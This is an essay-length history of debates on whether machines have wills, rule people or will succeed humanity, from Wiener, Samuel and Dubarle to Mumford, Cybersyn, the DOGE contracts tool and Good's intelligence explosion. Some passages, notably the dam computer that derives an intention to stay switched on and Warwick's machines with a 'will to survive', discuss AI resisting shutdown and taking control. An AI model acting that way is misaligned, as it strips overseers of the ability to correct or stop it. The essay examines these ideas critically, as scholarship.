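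Samuel's concession matters more than the odds, because if enough complexity could produce a machine that acts independently, then machines lack a will only in a certain period, and he can't rule out a machine having one merely because it is a machine. He also relied on people understanding what they build. He told Burck that it takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", to instruct a machine to be intelligent than to duplicate the intelligence. Yet the same article describes the Perceptron, a machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognise letters as successful responses strengthened its connections. Its builder had to understand how the connections were strengthened, but not necessarily the pattern that resulted.

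In 1981 P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on a 1952 paper in which Wiener was fairly calm about automatic machinery. Samuel liked the paper and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see how much computers would benefit people and how little his fears were justified. In his covering letter, Samuel admitted he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

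Samuel particularly approved of a sentence from 1952 in which Wiener wrote that the machine was at a much lower level of organisation than a human being, and that its dangers were not those of "an independent will and purpose" but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. In his first draft on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), dated 3 March, Samuel explained that Wiener's calm rested partly on his belief that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel thought that chips with a million circuit elements had made this belief out of date. In the next day's version he added that the computer's inferiority was no longer so marked, "but the conclusion is still valid". He gave no new reason for the conclusion, though he had just weakened Wiener's. In another passage he even supposed that the new chips would have made Wiener's obsession much worse.

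Two decades without a catastrophe count against Wiener's feeling in 1960 that the danger was coming nearer, but they are weak evidence about machines far more capable than those of 1981. The sentence Samuel approved of denies that machines have a will, but not that they are dangerous. By 1981 the two men's disagreement was over how much harm people could do by using computers stupidly.

### Whether feedback amounts to purpose

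A philosopher might defend Samuel by saying that a machine's purposes are not its own. Richard Taylor had argued along these lines in 1950, against the 1943 paper that classed a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. Some of his complaints were about wording, such as that by the paper's definition a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. His more important objection was that nobody can say what an inanimate object's goal is without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

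An observer of a torpedo that steers toward noise might say that its goal is the noise, the propeller, the ship or the sinking of the ship. The torpedo's path is consistent with all of these. People naturally choose the sinking because they know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, published in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They listed his objections, including his attack on their claim that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They also rebuked him for offering no account of purpose himself. In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted this point but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms, and he supplied an account based on belief and desire. He used both words broadly. For example, he would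 say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Taylor has the stronger argument about the ordinary meaning of "purpose". Few people would say that a torpedo wants anything, and correcting an error is not obviously the same as wanting. But the more broadly he defines belief and desire, the less clear it is that every machine must lack them.

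His objection also supports Samuel less than it seems to. Suppose the ship tows a noisemaker. The torpedo turns toward the noisemaker, and the ship escapes. The navy wanted to sink the ship, but the torpedo followed the noise. If only people have purposes, a machine cannot share them, and it acts on whatever signal its builders have connected to its steering. Wiener's worry about literal-mindedness begins with this difference between what people want and what the machine responds to, so the view that only people have purposes makes the worry easier to state.

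### Intelligence without ambition

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker defends a conclusion like Samuel's without Samuel's view of the human will. Pinker rejects the idea of an immaterial soul and, like Wiener, explains purpose by feedback, so he cannot say that machines have no purposes at all. He argues instead that they would have no reason to acquire the purpose of ruling people.

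Pinker argues that frightening stories about AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans have both because they evolved through natural selection, a competitive process that joined their reasoning to a drive to dominate rivals and amass resources. Nobody has to build that drive into a computer. Even a machine that did want power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its processors, power supply and robots. Pinker advises against building a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off.

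This is a good answer to Wiener's story of the jinni with a grudge and to his analogy with the clever slave. Pinker also disputes the harder case, in which a machine does damage by pursuing the goal people gave it. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He holds that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

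Pinker's claim about the machine's understanding conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. One of his examples is an AI that has to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. The machine might understand that people don't want the town flooded, but that knowledge will affect what it does only if its goal gives the knowledge some weight. Pinker could answer that engineers would build a machine to act on what people mean, and that such a machine would benefit from understanding them. But then its good conduct depends on the engineers having given it the right goal, which is the problem Wiener raised.

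Pinker's claim about people is stronger. He says that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. He finds it odd to suppose that the same societies will suddenly hand the physical world to untested machines. This is evidence that people can bring dangerous technology under control, but it has nothing to do with whether machines have a will. Trains have none, and they killed people until engineers improved them. Learning from accidents also requires accidents that are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive, which is why Wiener thought nobody could learn to manage a nuclear war this way.

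In 2019 Pinker also argued for calm on the grounds that AI systems handled only narrow tasks requiring no stepwise or abstract reasoning. This is no longer true of the leading systems, so his case now depends on his other arguments.

### Derived intentions that nobody wants

Samuel's reply would answer Wiener's argument if every intention derived from the programmer's were also acceptable to her, but this doesn't follow. The goal she states is only part of what she cares about. An intention is derived if it helps to achieve that goal, but it is acceptable only if it also respects the other things she cares about. Samuel would need to add that the stated goal leaves out nothing the machine might damage while pursuing it.

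Suppose that a programmer tells a clinic's computer to make the average wait as short as possible. Three patients arrive together. One needs a prescription and one has a sprained wrist, and each will take the doctor 10 minutes. The third has chest pains and will take 60. If the doctor sees the short cases first, the patients wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. If she sees the patient with chest pains first, they wait 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of about 43. The computer therefore derives the subsidiary intention of leaving long cases until last. If people with sprained wrists keep coming in, the patient with chest pains may wait all day.

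The computer has no will and has not malfunctioned, and each step follows from the programmer's instruction. She would still be appalled by the result. Samuel might protest that she never intended it. But then a working machine has produced something nobody intended, and his two kinds of intention don't cover the case. She can add a rule about urgent patients once she notices that she needs one.

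Subsidiary intentions also weaken Pinker's argument that a machine would need a primate's motives to resist people. Suppose the computer at his dam can plan, represent its own off switch and affect whether the switch is used. Because the water level may drift if someone switches the computer off, staying on would help to achieve its goal. It could derive the intention to stay on just as the clinic's computer derived its order of patients, without enjoying power or fearing death. A thermostat cannot do this because it cannot represent its own switch, but only evidence about real systems can show how far this reassurance extends to more complex machines.

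### What the absence of a will leaves standing

Some fears of machine dominance depend on the machine having a will of its own. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer develops an independent intelligence, takes over the world and enslaves humanity. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places the film among other stories of the period about technology out of control. Samuel's objection is effective against the film, but not against Wiener's example of a machine that wins a nuclear war on points, because that machine only follows the rules of its game.

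Wiener's first premise was that a machine can act in ways its makers do not want. A machine without a will cannot do this by pursuing aims that nobody gave it, but the clinic's computer shows that taking instructions literally can alone produce the same result.

His second premise concerned correction. It is somewhat reassuring that a machine without a will has no pride or grudge to make it resist correction, but it can still act too fast for people to correct it. Burck cites a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, two writers in *Science*, that military computers may react before the people who nominally make the judgements have time to make them.

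The premise about handing over decisions concerns people, and nobody in this dispute denies that people have wills, except perhaps as a matter of philosophy. A machine's lack of a will may even add to the danger. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, "there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men". He worried because a computer is single-minded, whereas human thought serves many motives at once. People expect a human official to do the right thing in unforeseen circumstances, and an official can refuse a monstrous order. A machine that merely carries out its programmer's intentions cannot be relied on to do either.

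The belief that machines are only instruments may also encourage people to give them more to do. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and that some perplexing problems should "in all justice" go to machines. Burck thought competition would keep businesses careful, because a company that left its judgement to a computer would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. Wiener's economic argument implied that competition would instead force employers to automate once their rivals had. Neither settled whether competition restrains or increases reliance on machines, and the answer does not depend on whether computers have wills.

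If the intentions in a machine are always those of the people who instruct it, as Samuel argued, then anyone whose life the machine governs is subject to their intentions, a consequence he did not pursue. These people certainly have wills of their own, and they may not want to be corrected.

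## The view that machines let some people rule others

In a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* for the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a theologian with a strong interest in logic, described how a state might rule people through machines. The book had come out two months earlier, and only in English. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that France had no real computer when Dubarle wrote.

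### What the machine for governing would compute

Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints Dubarle's French text, which begins with the speed of the new calculators. One of them could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, before the shell landed, while a skilled human needed at least two days. He thought such calculators belonged to a larger class of machines that gather information and turn it into knowledge or a decision. This class included the gun predictor, a chess machine and a machine that ran a postal-cheque office.

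A machine for governing would collect figures on, for example, production and the market. It would combine them with the average psychology of the population and the *mesures* open to the government at that moment, and calculate how events would probably develop. In French, *mesures* can mean either measurements or steps a government takes. Wiener translated it as quantities to be measured, but Triclot's reading, which includes the effects of policy, suits a machine meant to govern. Dubarle thought such a machine could also find the most favourable decision, within limits, much as a chess machine finds a move.

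Dubarle took the comparison with games from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of games deals with choices that have results depending on what other people choose. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every game and the only one to coordinate them all. Anyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. Dubarle stressed that the state could force this choice on people just by playing the game, without violence from outside it. Suppose, to invent a case, that a merchant holds back grain in the hope of a higher price. The state has foreseen this and sells from its own stores in the week his loans fall due. He goes bankrupt, and the other merchants start cooperating with the state.

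### Why it needs predictable people

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. He considered the volume of information a serious problem, but he worried more about the stability of prediction, because the rules of the human game are incomplete and change as the players react to the results. He mentioned the Gallup poll, which had just wrongly forecast that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election.

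A forecast of people's behavior can fail because they hear it. Suppose that 100 drivers cross a river every morning, and a machine correctly forecasts that 30 will take the bridge and 70 the tunnel. The forecast comes true if no driver hears it. But if the radio broadcasts it, drivers head for the quiet bridge, and the number there becomes, say, 100 minus the number forecast. Then 70 drivers take the bridge after a forecast of 30, and only 30 take it if the forecast is corrected to 70.

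The machine could restore its accuracy by keeping the forecast secret or by persuading the drivers to let it assign their routes. These options correspond to the two conditions that Dubarle thought could stabilise prediction. In the first, most players remain unaware enough for shrewder players to exploit them, and the shrewder players may even organise a way to paralyse the consciousness of the masses. In the second, the players have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

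He went too far in saying that a forecast comes true only under these two conditions. A public forecast of 50 also comes true, because it allows for the drivers' reaction. But the machine can calculate that number only if it has an accurate model of how the drivers react and they keep reacting the same way. Once they realise that the forecast allows for their reaction, they may try to outguess it. A government that wants reliable forecasts therefore has a reason to keep people ignorant or obedient, even if it began with no wish to oppress them.

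Dubarle feared a vast world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses might be possible only through deliberate injustice. He thought any clear-sighted person would find such a state worse than hell. He suggested that the teams creating cybernetics add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Less than two years later, Dubarle sounded much calmer. In the September 1950 issue of *Esprit*, he wrote that the resources for scientific government barely existed and that there was still time to think about it. Triclot calls this position deflationary. The journal's editor, Albert Béguin, continued the political attack, denouncing technocrats who wanted to lead society by efficiency and statistics alone. Triclot also finds a local source for Dubarle's original image. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project to build a calculating machine, modelled his design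 on the division of labour in an office, and his project failed in 1952. A French reader in 1948 could easily have seen a computer as a mechanical version of an administration. Dubarle had changed his mind about the timing, but he had not answered his own earlier point about predictable people.

### Wiener's reply

In 1954 Wiener quoted Dubarle at length on a machine for governing, then replied that the danger lay in the people who would use it. He added that political leaders could rule others in much the same way without a machine, through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived "mechanically". He thought that a machine for governing in this looser sense was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, made up of policy-makers who followed the theory of games as a routine. He suspected that the Russians had refined the theory by counting their opponents'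 fatigue as part of the game.

A ruler needs less uniformity than Wiener assumed when he offered the reassurance that a machine could dominate only a society whose members no longer differed. Suppose that each of a million people has a 30 per cent chance of buying a car this year and decides independently of the others. Nobody can say who will buy one, but the total will very probably fall within 1,000 of 300,000. An official deciding how much petrol to import needs only that total. Dubarle had assumed only average psychology and some statistical regularity.

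Averages become unreliable when people copy one another or react to the official, as the drivers did to the radio. People's ability to respond to such a machine therefore protects them more than their differences do. Wiener's remark about political techniques suggests that a ruler whose machine cannot handle the population could try to remove this protection by making people's behavior simpler.

Wiener's reply also contains two accounts of who would rule. In one, some people use a machine to rule others. In the other, the machine is an organisation made of flesh and blood, and its directors may be parts of it too. An ambitious official of the kind Wiener later called a gadget worshipper might think he was using the system, even though anyone in his post would have to do the same things. Wiener did not choose between these accounts, and later writers have taken up both.

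### Mumford's machine made of people

Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities and technology, argued that the first great machines were made of people. He wrote that from about the fourth millennium BC, kings in the Near East assembled labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies from specialised, replaceable human parts. These could deliver thousands of horsepower centuries before anyone harnessed a horse or made a wheel. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) calls this way of organising production authoritarian and describes it as immensely powerful but unstable. Democratic technics, which he considered weak but durable, is small-scale production that a farmer or craftsman directs himself, even when he uses machines.

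In the ancient system, the king dominated by force, myth and the chain of command, and people could often stop him. Villages resisted, so even Rome left them a good deal of autonomy. One break in communication could also bring down the whole system. The machine's underlying weakness was that its parts were people with purposes of their own. In Mumford's view, automation and "cybernetic direction" have removed this dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms".

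This is the best argument in the essay. A tyrant needs tax collectors, clerks and soldiers, and any of them may stall or refuse. If machines do their work, he needs the consent of fewer people. Arthur Samuel found it reassuring that a machine has no will, but in this argument that helps the tyrant, because a machine without a will can't refuse him.

Mumford writes that authority in the modern system lies in the system itself, rather than in a stronger tyrant. Nobody visible gives orders, and even the managers and scientists are trapped. The system holds everyone else by what he calls a "magnificent bribe". People may have food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that earlier ruling classes could hardly obtain, provided they take everything the system supplies and ask for nothing else.

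The bribe plausibly explains why most people comply, but Mumford offers much less evidence that the elite are trapped. He says that they identify the system's good with their own and feel an irrational compulsion to extend their control. This could describe people who enjoy power and want more of it. Mumford does not show that most of the elite would like to stop but cannot.

Mumford also leaves it uncertain whether anyone could stop the system. Hong describes the megamachine, Mumford's later name for it, as technocracy plus bureaucracy and as essentially uncontrollable. Yet Mumford calls his 1964 essay a warning, not a prediction, and proposes cutting the system back until people can intervene and choose other purposes. He wanted cities rebuilt for walkers, and he welcomed giving mothers back the initiative in childbirth. His favourite example was the astronaut John Glenn, who survived a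 failure of his capsule's automatic controls by steering it himself and said afterwards, "Now let man take over!" Glenn could take over because his capsule had manual controls. Mumford admitted that the command was "easier to utter than obey".

### Technique without a master

The French social thinker Jacques Ellul went further than Mumford. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he held that technique had become autonomous. By *technique* he meant every method, in any field of human activity, that people arrive at by reason and that is the most efficient of its time. This covers filing systems, advertising and training courses as well as machines. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defends this broad definition by arguing that people now use the word "technology" almost as broadly.

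According to Winner, Ellul thought technique came to dominate because people stopped discussing their ends. They assume that everyone knows what happiness or justice is, and they look for the best means of achieving it. Means can be compared and improved, so they take up all the attention. Eventually people choose by efficiency, and words such as "liberty" no longer affect what they do. In Ellul's view, people still desire, think and decide at every step, but technique has already shaped how they do so. He counted himself among the people it had remade.

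It is hard to see who could stop a process of this kind. Ellul wrote that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy", which assumes that people lose autonomy to the same extent that technique gains it. That does not follow from his description. A surgeon who adopts a more efficient stitch can still decide whether the operation is worth doing. Ellul's conclusion also requires that people who choose means by efficiency will sooner or later choose ends the same way.

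Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, used "autonomous technology" as a general label for the belief that technology has escaped human control. He thought the belief pointed to something real, though he did not take it literally. He compared technology to a car whose driver no longer has the relation to it that people expect a user to have with a tool, although nobody claims that the driver's seat is empty.

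Winner called one such change reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His example is the fashion for speed-reading courses. People read for many purposes, including slow reflection, but the courses measure words per minute and comprehension, and a student who accepts those measures begins to read for the score. The same thing happens in a technical organisation to people who learn to value speed, precision and output at work and then judge everything else by them.

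Winner also distinguished using a technology from what he called utilising it. A carpenter uses a hammer because she chooses the purpose, picks the tool and swings it. A person who switches on a light only utilises electricity, because she had no say in the purposes or design of the vast system that supplies it. Telling her to use electricity wisely helps little, because other people settled most of the important questions when they built the network. Winner therefore thought the usual debate about the use and misuse of technology came too late. He wanted people to argue about design in public, as they argue about laws, and he complained that engineers took even mild suggestions of this kind as a wish to return to the Middle Ages. He thought people could question and rebuild these arrangements, though he did not name a ruler whom they could remove.

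Winner quoted an objection from Seymour Melman's book *Pentagon Capitalism*: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman thought that anyone who saw people as prisoners of their weapons would give up, whereas someone who identified the top decision-makers and their methods could act. Winner conceded that such criticism made a great deal of sense and that his own approach left out much of politics. As a disturbing example of how people can abuse the idea of runaway technology, he cited Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed technology for the crimes of the regime he had served. Winner called this kind of excuse intelligible but unjustifiable.

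Speer's excuse does not refute Ellul, because a belief can be true even if guilty men find it convenient. But it does show the harm the belief does when it is false. Speer had run a large part of the war economy and could have refused. Calling him a victim of technique shifts attention from his decisions to the character of the age.

### Tiqqun's cybernetic hypothesis

Dubarle's sentence about the machine for governing reappears at the start of Tiqqun's *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, published in 2001 in the French radical journal *Tiqqun*. Tiqqun argues that cybernetics has replaced liberalism as the idea by which governments rule. In this account, liberalism rested on the fable that private vices produce public benefits. Under the cybernetic hypothesis, all behaviour, biological or social, is seen as programmable and reprogrammable, and each person's conduct is judged by whether it helps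 a larger system survive.

Tiqqun attributes the programme to a "diffuse constellation of agents" who believe the same story, rather than to a small group of conspirators, and describes the founders of the field as ordinary men mobilised by a war. These agents rule by continuously extracting information from people and using it to correct them. As evidence of this ambition, Tiqqun cites the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who wanted to replace the old idea of sovereign power with the coordination of information and decisions. In Tiqqun's summary, this required sensors that capture everything the "subjects" send out, a way to correlate the results, and closeness to every living community. Because there is no headquarters to capture, Tiqqun concludes that criticism is useless and that people must fight and defeat the cybernetic hypothesis.

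The text is careless with its evidence. *Reading The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2010) notes that it quotes many sources without precise references, and it dates Deutsch's book to 1953, ten years too early. More seriously, its idea of domination is too broad. The internet, genetic engineering, policing, advertising and almost anything else that collects information and acts on it count as cybernetics. By this standard, a secret police file is hard to distinguish from a telephone line for reporting burst water pipes, since both feed information about people to an authority that acts on it. But the caller wants the pipe mended and can complain if nobody comes, whereas the person in the file may not know that it exists. The important difference is who can see and change the goal, and a theory that condemns every feedback loop cannot account for it.

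### Beer's attempt in Chile

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cyberneticist, thought that feedback could protect people's freedom to run their own affairs. His viable system model, set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), describes what any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. System 1 consists of the units that do the work, such as the factories in an industry. System 2 keeps them from getting in one another's way, and System 3 allocates resources and manages the whole from day to day. System 4 studies the outside world and the future. System 5 decides the organisation's purpose. Each unit in System 1 is itself a viable system with the same five functions, so the pattern repeats from the workshop to the nation.

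Beer based his case against central command on Ashby's requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the conditions it may face. Suppose that a ministry oversees 100 factories and each can be in any of 10 conditions. The industry then has 10<sup>100</sup> possible conditions, and no ministry could prepare a response to each. If every factory deals with its own troubles, it needs only 10 responses, and the ministry can attend to the problems that factories cannot solve alone. On this argument, a government needs local autonomy to govern competently.

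In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at Chile's state development corporation, invited Beer to apply these ideas to the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. The project became known as Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters, and a computer program checked whether each figure had moved outside its expected range. If it had, the factory was told first, and the warning went up to the next level only if the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time. The designers also built a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls, but it remained a prototype and was never used to run the economy.

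When truck owners and other opponents of the government went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. The project ended with the military coup of 11 September 1973.

In January 1973 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that a computer was running Chile, and critics saw the system as a tool for central control. Beer replied that he had designed it to leave decisions with the factories and wanted workers to help build the models of their own plants. The historian Eden Medina, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), takes his intentions seriously but finds that the engineers who modelled the factories dealt mostly with managers and that workers had little part in the design.

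The requirement that the factory be told first protected people on the spot by giving them time to act before their superiors knew. But the rule was part of a program, and whoever controlled the program could remove the delay. The strike also showed that one telex network could serve both local autonomy and a government that needed to coordinate a response from the capital. Requisite variety does not prevent such a change of use either. It implies that a centre cannot manage everything well, but a centre may accept managing badly or reduce the variety it faces by forbidding things.

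Beer liked to tell how he had explained the model to Allende by drawing it one system at a time. When he reached System 5, he was about to say that it was the president, but Allende spoke first: "At last, the people." It was a good answer, but nothing in the diagram ensured that the people would hold that position.

### Rule by owners and rule by nobody

In December 1964 a student speaker at Berkeley urged his listeners to put their bodies on the gears of the machine until it stopped. Winner, who traced his interest in the subject to this speech, quotes the speaker's wish to send a message "to the people who run it, to the people who own it". The speaker assumed that the machine had owners who could be made to listen. Ellul denies that any such person is in charge, as do Mumford and Tiqqun for the most part.

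The claim that owners rule through machines and the claim that nobody rules need different evidence. If owners rule, the system's conduct should change when people with different aims, and the authority to act on them, take over, whereas if nobody rules, the new people should end up doing much the same as the old. The remedies also differ. Elections, courts, the break-up of monopolies and public ownership all work by changing who gives the orders or what they may order, so they achieve little against a system whose pressures would push anyone in charge to act the same way. People have to redesign such a system, depend on it less, or agree with their rivals to stop together.

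Practical dominance is also always over particular people. A benefit system dominates a claimant who can neither correct nor escape it, even if a minister can rewrite its rules tomorrow. Rule by owners differs from rule by nobody in that a few people keep the effective control that everyone else has lost.

Writers on the subject often shift between saying that machines rule people and saying that some people rule others through machines. When the anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Dubarle's review in October 2021, France was requiring people to show a digital health pass to enter many public places. The group wrote that the machine governs us, and in the next sentence that the technocracy hides behind its screens. The second statement fits the case better. A waiter could not overrule a scanner that rejected a customer's pass, but the government that had introduced the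 pass was able to suspend it, and did so in March 2022.

The group also reprinted a 1980 *Le Monde* article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the college that trains senior French officials. Kalfon counted 120,000 automated files in France and calculated that the average person appeared in 200 of them. He wrote that clumsy administration used to let people escape its notice, and that computers made this harder. He was unsure whether people had lost a freedom or merely a convenience. But he was certain that people still chose the questions the machines answered, and he thought that officials who hid behind the machine were giving up freedom.

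An American case from 2025 supports him. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, published by the news organisation ProPublica that June, describes a program written by Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care. He worked for DOGE, the cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up, and his program used a language model to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable" and sometimes valued contracts worth a few thousand dollars at $34 million. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the labelled contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia said that nobody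 should simply follow his code's output, and it is unclear how much the cancellations depended on its labels.

The tool had faults that nobody wanted, but people were in charge of it. Lavingia could have changed its instructions in an afternoon, and his superiors could have discarded the list. The veterans and researchers who relied on the contracts could do neither. The case also supports Mumford's point about disobedient parts. Reading that many contracts would once have taken a large staff who knew the hospitals and might have objected, but with the tool one newcomer could produce a verdict on all of them.

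Rule by nobody is harder to establish, because it requires showing that people at the top tried to change course and could not, or that replacing them made no difference. Some researchers now forecast a version of it, called gradual disempowerment, in which institutions slowly stop needing human participation. The closest historical example may be the arms race that Wiener called a machine for governing in operation on both sides. The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile grew until about 1986, even as leaders of very different temperaments replaced one another. Each government could have stopped building, but each believed that it would be in danger if it stopped alone. The stockpile shrank after the two governments negotiated terms and agreed on inspectors to check them.

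## The view that machines will succeed humanity

Dubarle, Mumford and Ellul all assumed that the machine would continue to need people, as rulers, servants or parts. Other writers have expected machines to eventually manage without people and succeed them. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, proposed this in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

### Butler's machines and the people who tend them

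According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machines and evolution in the nineteenth century, Butler obtained Darwin's book soon after he reached New Zealand. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 he published a letter there, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. It described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. Butler wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks might one day die out as prehistoric reptiles had. He also argued that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

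Butler thought that "subservience to the use of man" played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. People build more of the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest, so his explanation doesn't require machines to have any ambition. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. He expected machines to treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs, kindly on the whole, because they would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He added that eating meat had made animals happier overall, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant this reassurance.

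Butler wrote that the reproduction of machines would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that they might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people were keen to supply them. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He wrote that if people found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. This test is too easy to fail. Victorians could not have given up all their steam engines without disaster, but they still had effective control because they could stop or redesign any particular engine.

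In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has carried out a version of this programme. Its people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose after a long dispute over a mangle popular with washerwomen. They acted on a treatise whose author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either, yet nobody says the clover has no reproductive system. He adds that few creatures directly produce their own kind, since a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar. He grants that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

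The clover shows that a species can flourish while another species performs an essential step in its reproduction. Machines likewise need people to build them, but people, unlike bees, can agree to stop. They may find this hard if each manufacturer profits by continuing, and then Butler's machines could keep advancing without ever being able to build themselves. Butler also defended the opposite view. In a letter of 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body, and a second Erewhonian author argues the same.

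### Turing's remark and Good's explosion

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) proposed that a schoolmaster could educate a machine through a typewriter, with two keys to signal pleasure and pain. Once such machines existed, he thought, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which the same idea appears.

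Turing gave this prediction one sentence, at the very end, and did not explain how a machine that plays chess and bridge would go from being cleverer than people to controlling them. Butler's account of growing dependence could supply the missing step. Turing also did not say whether he would welcome the outcome. The only people he described as afraid were intellectuals worried about their jobs, and he told them they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

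The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper, though Good named it only later. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

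This argument is not quite a proof, although *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, Gizmodo's extract from a book by James Barrat, calls it a "simple and elegant proof". Suppose the first such machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. If *r* is 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and five generations add about 132 points. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good's definition requires, but an explosion also requires the gains to keep growing or the generations to come ever faster.

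This is positive feedback, and its strength depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Machines that do research might supply the extra effort, but they would have to add it faster than the problems got harder. AI laboratories' figures for how much of their work AI does do not show whether this is happening, because AI could do nearly all the work while the improvements kept shrinking.

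Good began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of Wiener's worries were about whether machines would meet this condition. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good himself changed his mind. Barrat reports that in autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

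### Heirs and competitors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared the work of the retina with that of robot vision programs, then scaled up to estimate that the whole brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Both reached it on time or early. Since the supercomputers of 2010 could not do what a brain does, either his estimate was too low or they lacked something other than speed.

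Moravec thought that people could join their successors. In his best-known passage, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program to simulate it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs in a computer. In *God and Golem*, Wiener had considered a related idea, that a person could in principle travel by telegraph, though he thought humanity might never be able to do it in practice.

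Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, presented a similar forecast as a warning in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that economic pressure would drive automation and that arms races would give weapons more autonomy. He also argued that machines that happened to modify themselves toward a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist people who tried to switch them off. He thought humans would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". In the book's blurb, the publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years.

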